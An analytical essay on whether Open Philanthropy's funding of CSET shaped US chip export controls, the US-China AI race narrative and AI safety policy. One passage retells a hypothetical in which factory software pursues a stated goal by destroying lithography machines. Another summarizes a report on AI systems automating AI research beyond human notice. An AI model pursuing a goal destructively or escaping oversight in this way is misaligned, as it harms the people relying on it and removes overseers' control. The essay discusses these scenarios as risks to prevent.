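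CSET's chip papers came close, in substance, to calling for the largest possible lead in chip manufacturing, though they did not call for one in AI. Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that their plan would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chip production for the foreseeable future. They also proposed fixed cutoffs, under which China's factories would fall further behind every time the leaders moved ahead. So Sullivan's new goal agreed with what CSET's researchers wanted for factories, but went well beyond what they had wanted for chip sales.

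### Did CSET direct the policy?

Jacobin has made the strongest public case that the controls came from CSET. In 2023 it wrote that longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future, were "key players" in Biden's decision to impose them. Its 2024 article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* went further, saying the controls gave every indication of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

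The later interviews support much of Jacobin's 2023 claim. Former CSET staff held important posts and pushed for the controls, and Jacobin had worked this out from public documents two years before The Wire China's sources described it. But Jacobin named Khan and Kevin Wolf as the most significant advocates of controls to come from CSET, apart from Matheny, while officials later named Chhabra as a key architect.

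Wolf's case shows why it is hard to infer influence from agreement. He ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and joined CSET as a senior fellow in February 2022. Biden had approved the controls by about then. Two months after the controls were published, Rasser and Wolf (2022) argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got their scope, scale and timing right. This shows that Wolf supported the rule while at CSET, but he had developed his expertise before he joined.

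Jacobin also misdated a quotation about the Commission's goal of staying two generations ahead of China, attributing it to a lengthy 2019 report. The quotation comes from the final report, which the Commission submitted on March 1, 2021. A summary published the next day, *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021), contains the same sentence.

The Commission's recommendation arrived after Biden's team had begun work on equipment controls. The wrong date makes the Commission seem to have set out the policy for Congress three years before Biden adopted it. A bigger problem with using the sentence as evidence is that its goal, a two-generation lead, is the one Sullivan abandoned when he announced the new policy.

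The Commission's connection to longtermism is also unclear. Jacobin connects Schmidt to the movement through his philanthropy and his interest in the dangers of AI, but readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many people share that interest without being longtermists.

The interviews contradict the claim that CSET directed the policy. CSET had no authority over its former employees, who needed the support of Sullivan, the Principals Committee and the president, and had to overcome opposition from the Treasury. The resulting rule went against CSET's advice on both chip sales and allies. Jacobin's 2023 concession that the policy might not be the direct product of longtermists is better supported.

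### What would have happened without CSET?

Without Chhabra's group, the same rule seems unlikely to have come out on the same date. The group already had a plan when it began work during the transition, and it still needed almost two years to overcome opposition from other departments and industry. A new team that first had to learn how the supply chain worked would probably have taken longer. That team might have had nothing ready to publish when China's reaction to Pelosi's visit created a political opening.

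Controls on equipment would probably have come anyway. Trump's officials had already acted against SMIC and against ASML's most advanced machines, the Commission favored more controls, and the Pentagon was worried. McGuire could have brought much of the necessary knowledge to the NSC by himself. Republicans in Congress also wanted tougher measures, and welcomed the 2022 rule while asking for more.

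CSET's research probably did more to improve these controls than to bring them about. Former officials told The Wire China that the hardest part of export control is getting the technical parameters right, and the government got them wrong in its first Huawei restrictions. Without CSET's work on which machines mattered and which countries made them, Washington might well have issued a rule with more loopholes and fixed it later.

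CSET's role is most uncertain in the ban on AI chips. McGuire and the Pentagon also supported the ban, so it did not depend on CSET alone. But the Treasury and Commerce opposed going so far, and without determined, well-prepared people arguing against them, they might have limited the ban to military buyers, as Khan himself had once proposed. That compromise might not have lasted long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rule appeared, and the attention that followed would have made it easier to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. The government could plausibly have issued a narrower rule in 2022 or 2023 and a broader one later, and Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s in the meantime.

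Open Philanthropy's money had less effect than these people did. Matheny had already run a government research agency and Buchanan was an established cybersecurity scholar, so either might have joined the administration without CSET. Khan is a better example of what the grant made possible, because he did his main work on the chip supply chain at CSET and went from there to the NSC. The foundation therefore deserves a real share of the credit or blame for the equipment controls. Its role in the ban on AI chips was more indirect. It helped launch the careers of some officials who pushed for the rule, but it had also paid for research that advised against such a ban.

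## Did CSET make the race narrative stronger?

CSET probably strengthened the competition narrative somewhat, mainly by showing Washington a practical way to hold China back. The evidence that it strengthened the race narrative is much weaker. Journalists, defense contractors and technology executives were describing an AI race before CSET opened in 2019, and some of CSET's own researchers criticized the idea. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference CSET made in either direction.

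### How often did journalists describe AI as a contest?

Some of the most useful evidence comes from CSET itself. For its August 2020 paper *Mainframes*, Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Foreign Affairs and Defense One, a military news site. They looked for what they called the competition frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. These could be governments or companies, so "battle for talent" counted as well as "arms race".

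They also sorted the articles by whether they used the frame to explain the state of the world, used it to motivate a change, or criticized it. Most used it to explain, but the share that used it to motivate change or criticized it was growing. In the United States, the people most often associated with the motivational use came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles containing the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, more than three years before CSET opened.

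Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, covering 2012 to 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then counted uses of four frames for AI, identifying the competition frame by terms such as "rivalry", "arms race" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

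| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human labor | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

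The competition frame occurred about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. That year, just after CSET opened, accounts for 43 percent of the frame's occurrences over the nine years, mostly because there was more coverage of AI overall. If the frame's 728 occurrences in 2020 amount to 1.3 percent of the year's AI articles, there were about 56,000 such articles, or 45 percent of the nine-year total. The frame's share was therefore about 1.3 percent in 2020, compared with about 1.4 percent over the previous eight years.

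Imbrie and colleagues drew a more worrying conclusion. They thought outlets for general readers had converged on the competition frame, perhaps because foreign policy specialists had hardened their language between 2012 and 2015. That explanation is a guess based on timing. If it is right, specialists can set the tone for the wider press, which is how one would expect a think tank to influence a narrative. But this hardening ended before CSET existed.

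Many of the 1,702 occurrences have little to do with China. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702, or 30 percent. Articles with the frame mentioned Google more than any other organization. AI companies made up 36 percent of the organizations mentioned, while universities and nongovernmental organizations together made up less than 8 percent. CSET would belong to one of those last two groups, so reporters can't have named it very often. They could still have picked up its ideas from officials.

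The researchers also checked a sample of 250 AI articles for any their search had missed, and found six. Six is a small number to extrapolate from, but at that rate the search would have missed about 2,900 of all the articles without a frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The mix of sources in the database also changed over the years, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

The larger limitation is that the data end in 2020, before the chip controls and ChatGPT. They cover CSET's first two years but none of the period when its former staff were in the White House. They also measure talk of competition in general, so they cannot show how many writers believed the competition had a finish line.

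Both studies explicitly criticize the race narrative. *Mainframes* says that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" about which uses of AI deserve priority, and warns that great powers that believe in a race might neglect safety. *Contending Frames* adds that a press focused on competition could make it harder for countries to work together on testing. Imbrie and his colleagues also considered American leadership in AI an important goal, so they rejected the race narrative while still accepting the competition narrative.

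### Who was already talking about a race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces the narrative back to 2017. It draws on a then-forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Blaming Silicon Valley for the narrative suits that funder fairly well, but the author disclosed the connection and also named CSET and Open Philanthropy among the influences on the Biden administration.

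The race narrative was already in the American press before Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles noticed at once. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the new contest to the space race. Wired ran a headline about a "New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, and the Wall Street Journal published "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018.

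The competition frame peaked in 2015, before fear of China took off in 2017, possibly because the frame includes rivalry between companies. There were also far fewer articles about AI in those years, so a small number of them could move the percentage a lot.

The table gives some of Transformer's examples of people and organizations that used the rivalry, together with what each of them wanted.

| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
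|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Its companies would overtake restricted American ones | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| 2019 | Mark Esper, Secretary of Defense | Its ambitions in AI were a danger | Technology companies to work with the military |
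| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its plans and progress should worry all Americans | More research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, tighter export controls |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the Trump administration | More than 30 mentions, in support of every proposal | Faster data center construction, looser copyright rules and more government use of AI |

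Most of these speakers had money or freedom from regulation at stake. According to Transformer, one official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Some of the others no doubt believed what they said. Either way, they did not need CSET's research and could ignore it when it was inconvenient. When Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET's earlier estimates of government spending did not support that.

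The stronger idea, that the first country to build AGI would win lasting dominance, reached the government later. Transformer reports that it became popular among policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025, Axios wrote that Biden's senior officials connected every move in AI to beating China. Transformer lists Schmidt, CSET and the research organization RAND among those who seem to have shaped the administration's thinking, but it cites no CSET publication that argues for a race to AGI.

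The best-known arguments for such a race came from outside CSET. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a RAND draft. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake. Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic, had once given OpenAI $30 million, and also funded RAND, which Matheny went on to lead. It may therefore have strengthened the race narrative more through its ties to these organizations than through CSET.

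Transformer argues that the race to AGI is largely an American invention. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI, and its latest Five-Year Plan only proposes to "explore development paths" toward general AI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's compute into one project, which Transformer considers a precondition for a serious state effort. Transformer adds that several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will produce AGI and think AI must learn by acting in the physical world.

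Hannas and his colleagues at CSET concluded from similar statements that China might reach AGI first by another route. Both readings fit the statements, because a scientist can reject the American method and still want AGI. But a reader of Transformer would conclude that there is no race, while a reader of Hannas might think that America is pursuing AGI by the wrong method. Even if Hannas's report on language models strengthened the race narrative, it appeared only in 2025, when the narrative was already well established.

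The narrative survived a reversal of chip policy under Trump. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant the world would run on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. He was justifying chip sales by the same contest with China that Biden's officials had cited to restrict them. Since the narrative could be used to justify either policy, it would probably have flourished even if the United States had never adopted chip controls.

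### How can research feed a narrative without preaching it?

CSET may still have strengthened the race narrative in at least three ways, even if its own researchers disliked it.

The simplest way CSET could strengthen the race narrative is by supplying numbers. Reporters may lead with the most alarming finding, as Axios did with CSET's projection of doctorates, or get a number wrong, as the South China Morning Post did with the Chinese military's suppliers. Newspapers still come to CSET for this kind of material. In March 2026, the South China Morning Post turned to Cole McFaul for an article that appears on CSET's site as *US panel credits China's AI edge to open-source models, manufacturing dominance* (2026).

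Reassuring estimates can also get press coverage, as when MIT Technology Review reported the 2019 estimate of Chinese research spending. But a low estimate probably gets attention for less time, since it gives reporters and politicians less reason to return to the subject. CSET could therefore publish equal amounts of alarming and reassuring research and still leave the public more alarmed.

A second way to strengthen the race narrative is to make a rival's progress look controllable, because a contest looks more worth entering when it seems winnable. In 2018, officials who feared Chinese AI could propose spending more at home, or keeping out Chinese investors and students, but neither would obviously slow China down. CSET then published research on chipmaking equipment, including a memo that, according to CSET's website, "identifies chokepoints for limiting China's access".

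In his March 2021 Senate testimony, for example, Saif Khan said export controls were needed to ensure that democracies led in advanced chips, as Jacobin reported. He also urged the United States to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom. Governments have often negotiated with rivals while denying them technology, so the two recommendations don't necessarily conflict, although Jacobin called the combination paradoxical. But CSET had worked out the export controls in detail, down to particular machines, and had done nothing comparable for cooperation, so senators could easily act on the controls alone.

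This mechanism may have mattered most after ChatGPT. When the idea of a race to AGI spread through the administration, officials already had a policy for slowing China's access to compute, and the idea gave them a new reason to keep and extend it. CSET's work could thus have made the race narrative more useful to officials, even though its chip researchers had mostly argued on other grounds.

Research can also give officials a policy that takes rivalry for granted. Once chip controls exist, every proposal to loosen them starts an argument about what China would do with the chips, and that argument requires evidence. In December 2025, Bresnick and McFaul argued in The Hill against relaxing the controls, citing new evidence that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips. CSET lists the essay as *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025). They may well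 be right, but the controls create a steady demand for research on China as a military threat, and CSET is well placed to meet it.

Even safety measures can be justified in terms of competition with China. CSET's website describes an article by its researchers as urging better AI literacy and better reporting of AI incidents so that the United States can "maintain global leadership" as China's AI industry advances. Danzig had also wanted reporting systems, but he wanted the United States to build them with its opponents. The competitive argument may get incident reporting through Congress sooner, but each time someone makes it, they repeat the assumption that staying ahead of China matters most.

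CSET is most clearly responsible for the second of the three mechanisms. Reporters could find alarming numbers about China in many places, and Washington had plenty of other policies that presupposed rivalry, such as its measures against Huawei. But very few organizations were publishing detailed work on chip chokepoints in 2019 and 2020.

### What do effective altruists themselves think?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare. Larks (2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, and some readers there wondered whether their movement was partly to blame.

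Karthik Tadepalli argued there that export controls are enough to start an arms race. He called them a declaration of hostility that forces the two economies apart, so that each country has less to lose from racing. He also thought the controls were hard to justify unless one believes an arms race is coming anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, did not go that far, but he wrote that he had considered the work on export controls "bad and likely to exacerbate arms race dynamics" at the time and still did. Seeing effective altruists celebrate the controls as a great success had made him more inclined to think their future policy work would do net harm.

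In a related discussion on the Forum, a defender of CSET remembered it differently, as strongly opposed to escalation with China. In this account, effective altruists helped with CSET's early research showing that China's AI was less advanced than Washington believed, because they thought that false fears were making an arms race more likely. The defender found the chip work harder to judge, saying that it set China back but did not directly bring the United States closer to AGI. A critic replied that export controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness" and that the main motive in everything written about them was to beat China in AI. Another participant praised Toner for trying to dispel hawkish views, but had heard many people who worried about AI catastrophe express such views at a recent conference.

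The two sides mostly remembered different publications, and neither offered evidence of which publications influenced readers more. One participant found two CSET testimonies through the commission's list of witnesses and skimmed them. Neither testimony seemed to clearly encourage or oppose an arms race.

Tadepalli's argument goes too far in one respect. Export controls imply a rival, but not necessarily a race to AGI. A government might deny chips to a surveillance agency or a weapons laboratory simply because it dislikes what they do. CSET's chip papers therefore belong to the competition narrative rather than the race narrative. A Chinese official might not notice the distinction, particularly after the United States cut off every buyer in China.

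### The opposite accusation

People on the American right often make the reverse charge, that those who worry about AI safety are helping China win. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives criticized him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

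These critics mostly accuse safety advocates of being naive, but the harshest version of the charge is that effective altruists want China to win. That is very hard to believe, because Open Philanthropy funded CSET, which showed Washington how to cut off China's chipmaking equipment.

The milder version deserves a more serious answer, since safety rules could in principle slow American companies down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules matter so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. That may be a good argument, but it addresses who will win the race and doesn't challenge the idea that there is one. Toner and her co-authors took a similar approach in 2023, when they defended regulation partly by arguing that China was behind.

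Political pressure may explain some of CSET's language about competing with China. Analysts invite suspicion if they tell Congress that AI will be enormously powerful but that the US need not hurry to build it before China does. Presenting a safety proposal as a way to stay ahead is less risky. If this pressure did affect CSET's language, the competition narrative influenced CSET's writing at least as much as the reverse.

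### How could someone measure CSET's effect?

No published study seems to separate CSET's influence from everything else that worsened relations between the US and China after 2019. A researcher could partly address this by studying transcripts of congressional hearings from, say, 2015 to 2024. Coders would record whether each passage about AI and China described ordinary competition or a race whose winner would gain a permanent advantage. They would need strict definitions, because earlier studies of political metaphors have defined their terms inconsistently. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, proposes a method for AI policy meant to fix this.

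Comparing race language before and after 2019 would show little about CSET's effect, because the dispute over Huawei and the release of ChatGPT fall in the same period. A better test would compare members of Congress who heard CSET witnesses with similar members who did not. Suppose that race language rose from 10 to 30 passages per hundred in the first group and from 10 to 25 in the second. CSET's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, which is 5 passages per hundred, rather than the first group's full increase of 20. Even that could be too high, since committees that already fear China are more likely to invite experts on China.

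Tracing particular claims would help with this problem. If members of Congress stopped repeating inflated figures for Chinese AI spending soon after CSET published its 2019 estimate, and some of them cited it, that would be good evidence of a calming effect. The researcher could also check when speakers began to apply the word "chokepoint" to chips and whose work they cited. If they had mostly learned it from CSET, the critics' case would be much stronger.

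Transcripts would still leave out the private briefings where CSET's staff do much of their work with policymakers. CSET could partly fix this by publishing which congressional offices it has briefed, when, and on what subject.

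## What did the funding do for AI safety?

CSET's researchers explained to Washington how AI systems fail, and they proposed collecting accident reports, funding safety research and talking to China about the risks. It is hard to show that their papers changed a government decision. CSET's former staff had more effect. One worked on President Biden's main executive order on AI. Another, who also played a key role in designing the chip controls, helped lead the first official talks with China about AI risk.

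### How AI fails

Less than a year after CSET opened, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), by Imbrie and Kania, addressed the problem that had worried Open Philanthropy. Imbrie and Kania feared that militaries would rush to deploy untested AI systems to gain an advantage, and these systems would interact in ways nobody had predicted. They also thought talk of an "AI arms race" could make this worse. They wanted the United States to work with China and Russia on ways to correct misperceptions and prevent accidental escalation. In an op-ed a few weeks later, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, they suggested adding AI to existing dialogues on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons.

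Imbrie and Kania admitted that this cooperation carried a risk: if American researchers help China make its AI more reliable, they may also help it deploy AI weapons sooner. They did not resolve this trade-off. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that avoiding technical subjects is one way to limit the risk. Governments could, for example, share their experience of running safety institutes or agree on which dangerous capabilities should cause alarm. Such talks reveal little sensitive information, but they also do little to make any particular system safer.

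CSET also wrote for officials who knew almost nothing about the technology. Its *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, which began in 2021, divides the subject into three problems. Robustness means that a system keeps working safely in unfamiliar conditions. Assurance means that people can understand and check what it is doing. Specification means telling the system exactly what its designers want, which is easy for finding traffic lights in photographs and much harder for most other goals. DeepMind's safety team had developed this three-part scheme, so CSET's main contribution was explaining it to policymakers.

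*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) uses the same scheme to invent plausible disasters. In one, an American missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and strike back. In another, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the factory's six lithography machines, because a line with no chips to package can't have an unplanned outage. In a third, ambulance dispatchers don't step in when their software overwhelms a few hospitals, because its strange decisions had always worked out before.

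Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the conditions that make accidents likely. Their example was the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner wanted the government to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation. They also wanted it to build a national facility for testing AI systems and to pay for safety research, which received almost none of the billions spent on AI research each year. Their last recommendation was to work with allies, and they added in one sentence that preventing accidents "could even be an opportunity for engagement with China".

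### Signals, incident reports and loss of control

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how a government or company can convince others that it means what it says about AI. Their answer was to send costly signals, statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. CSET describes four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
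|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | Promising to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

Khan's 2021 proposal was to track other countries' chip purchases, whereas in the third example Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggested that a country might track its own chips to reassure others. If the United States did this too, monitoring could become part of a bargain with China.

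The paper became famous for its part in a dispute at OpenAI. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and she and her co-authors had compared the company's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her about it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was one of several sources of tension, and the episode provides little evidence about whether governments took its advice.

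CSET's researchers also developed the earlier idea of accident reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the United States had no coordinated policy for collecting and using such reports, and proposed a system combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. In January 2025, CSET published a standard template for the mandatory reports.

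Loss of control became a main subject in January 2026 with *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a closed workshop with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The companies were already using their newest models to help build the next ones. If AI systems take over most AI research, people will understand less of it and have less time to react when something goes wrong. In the worst case, progress inside a company could speed up enormously, and outsiders would not notice until the resulting systems began to act in the world.

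The participants disagreed about how likely this was, but most agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare. New evidence might not settle the disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works and would interpret the same data differently. Toner and colleagues therefore recommended finding ways to make companies disclose more about how they use AI in their research, but warned that better data might still not give enough notice.

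This report's subject is close to Open Philanthropy's original fear, but it appeared seven years after the first grant. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that CSET was only then hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI systems. Saif Khan helped organize the workshop or draft the report, and Ashwin Acharya, who had estimated China's AI spending in 2019, was a co-author. So CSET's work on China and chips helped train people who later wrote about loss of control.

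### Traces in American policy

Some policies that resemble CSET's advice came too early for its papers to have caused them. For example, a defense bill that became law in January 2021 called for research on "trustworthy AI" and required the government's standards agency to write a framework for managing AI risks. Arnold and Toner praised Congress for both measures in their brief six months later. CSET's staff might have influenced the bill through private briefings, but the brief isn't evidence that they did.

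The timing makes CSET's influence more plausible for incident reporting. Dixon and Frase published their proposal in March 2024, and federal legislators began proposing reporting systems that year, according to *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). But many other researchers also supported incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites Dixon and Frase as one of several works in a literature that generally supports the idea, some of it from 2022. Legislators could have taken the idea from any of these works, or from aviation, as Arnold and Toner had done.

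CSET's website lists a good deal of press coverage. National Defense, a defense industry magazine, interviewed Toner about AI accidents for *Algorithmic Warfare*. Axios featured the workshop report in *1 big thing* (2026), and TIME quoted Toner in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). Officials may read these articles, but the coverage is not evidence that anyone in government acted on them.

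Congressional testimony is stronger evidence that lawmakers were paying attention, though not always to CSET. In September 2024 Toner urged a Senate subcommittee to require more openness from AI developers and to protect whistleblowers. The hearing was called "Insiders' Perspectives", which suggests the senators invited her mainly because she had been on OpenAI's board.

The influence of CSET's former staff is easier to trace. Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI and worked on Biden's October 2023 order. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share their safety test results. It imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies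 to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. This was close to Khan's 2021 suggestion that cloud companies vet their largest customers.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had played a key role in drafting the order. RAND was by then led by Jason Matheny and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The foundation's money may therefore have influenced the order through both RAND and CSET, which makes it hard to say how much of the result depended on CSET. President Trump later revoked the order, so whatever the foundation achieved here was partly short-lived.

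Remco Zwetsloot, who led CSET's study of doctorates, later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Horizon places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It may turn out to matter more for safety than any of CSET's papers, but its fellows work on many subjects, including competition with China. Counting every fellow as a benefit for safety would be as misleading as counting everyone who used to work at CSET as a supporter of an AI race.

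### Talking to China

Biden took up AI safety late in his diplomacy with China. According to Chivvis and Hsia's Carnegie history, he and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on the risks of advanced AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The following January, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Bangkok to prepare for the talks.

The first official US-China meeting devoted to AI risk took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Chhabra, a CSET alumnus, had also helped build the chip controls.

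The controls came up at his talks in Geneva. The White House said afterward that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's Foreign Ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments did not issue a joint statement.

Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chivvis and Hsia report that China had never before agreed to shared language on AI and bilateral nuclear arms control, and they call the result a modest victory.

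The Lima statement is a fairly weak signal by the standards of *Decoding Intentions*. It constrains each leader a little, since breaking a public promise about nuclear weapons would be embarrassing. But it included no inspections, and an outsider could hardly tell how much a general relied on an AI system's advice. It may be most valuable as a precedent, because the two governments agreed on one danger from AI while restricting each other's trade.

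Imbrie and Kania had proposed talks of this kind four years before Woodside, but others were working on the idea too. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. CNAS (2021) also examined confidence-building measures between countries with military AI. The idea would therefore have been available without CSET. Chhabra's role in Geneva does not show that he started the talks, since the two presidents created the opening and Sullivan and Wang did the groundwork.

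Biden's officials saw the controls and the talks as parts of one policy. They meant to keep restricting technology while using diplomacy to persuade Beijing that they did not want to ruin its economy or provoke a war. A former White House official told Chivvis and Hsia that the United States could compete intensely and still stabilize the relationship "at a higher competitive equilibrium". Chivvis and Hsia largely agree, and think the competition would have been more dangerous without the diplomacy.

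Chinese officials tended to treat talks as a reward for good American behavior, and they argued that better ways of managing a crisis would only embolden the United States. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* adds that China may suspect that proposals for AI agreements are a covert way to contain it. China has an obvious reason for that suspicion because it has just lost access to the best chips.

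In one case from this period, the US traded away an export restriction for Chinese cooperation. Around the time of the Woodside summit, Washington removed a Chinese police institute from the Entity List, and China agreed to act against suppliers of chemicals for fentanyl. This gives some support to CSET's idea that restrictions can create leverage, but the trade was about drugs, and American analysts had concluded that the listing was purely symbolic. An administration would find it much harder to give up controls on advanced chips that it considered vital.

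### Did security credentials get safety a hearing?

Defenders of the grant can argue that officials who would ignore a philosopher's warning about human extinction might listen to a former intelligence official explain how a missile defense system could start a war. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written for donors, makes the related argument that safety may be easier to advance in policy when the subject is military AI.

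There is some evidence for this view. Arnold and Toner's brief reached readers of National Defense, who must have found its scenarios about missile defense and air strikes easy to understand. Biden's order used a defense law to make companies report on safety. Chhabra could speak about AI risk in Geneva as a senior NSC official, which no safety researcher outside government could have done.

But officials can listen to the security experts and take only their advice about security. When ChinaTalk's host asked Toner whether facts still mattered in Washington, she cited CSET's close work with the Biden administration on limits to American investment abroad. CSET had asked whether officials had the information they needed to enforce the limits. In this example, CSET was helping the government to compete, though Toner was speaking to a newsletter about China and might have chosen an example about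 safety for another audience.

Public discussion also mixes safety with competition. In February 2026, Toner appeared on CNN under a headline about the risk of a "Hindenburg-style disaster". CSET's summary of the interview begins with the global AI race and China's rapid progress, then turns to AI systems that help build other AI systems. A viewer could conclude either that the race is dangerous or that the United States needs to win it.

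CSET still publishes work on the export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 and listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, is about using location checks to catch smugglers who evade the controls.

Counting publications would not show how much of CSET's work was about safety, because the categories are too loose. CSET's list of work on assessing AI includes incident reporting and research on whether people can understand AI systems, but also an op-ed about Google's monopoly and a study of how an Army corps used AI to target artillery with two thousand fewer people. Toner, Xiao and Ding's 2023 essay is just as hard to classify, because they argued for regulating AI by describing China's weakness.

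Even a perfect count would measure effort rather than effect. One briefing that changed a rule would achieve more than twenty safety papers that nobody used. Academic citations are also a poor measure of effect, because they mostly show what other scholars read, and officials have no reason to cite what they learn in private meetings.

Testimony from officials would be better evidence. Chivvis and Hsia's interviews provide some for the chip research. Defenders of the grant need similar testimony about the safety papers, such as an official who remembers changing a testing requirement after reading *AI Accidents*. Without it, the evidence better supports the view that government used CSET's safety papers less than its work on China and chips.

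The argument about credentials is more convincing for people than for papers, but Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra all had credentials before CSET opened. Chhabra had served on the NSC under President Obama. Toner is a better example in the grant's favor, because she came from the AI safety community and gained much of her standing on national security at CSET.

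## Did the chip controls reduce or increase the danger the funder feared?

The chip controls have probably made America's lead in AI longer than it would otherwise have been, but they have also given China a lasting grievance. In a simple model of AI races, the race becomes safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than the hostility. By December 2026, there was fair evidence about the lead and much weaker evidence about the hostility. Even a long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, and American companies have mostly used theirs to build faster.

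### Why slowing China might make AI safer

The main safety argument for the controls is that a longer lead gives a company more time to test its systems. A company two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, while a company two months ahead cannot. Subsidies for American AI would also lengthen the lead, but they would bring powerful systems closer, which is partly why Muehlhauser had turned against them by 2023. Export controls are supposed to slow the rival without speeding up the leader, but when chips are scarce they also speed up the leader somewhat, because some of the chips that China cannot buy go to American companies instead.

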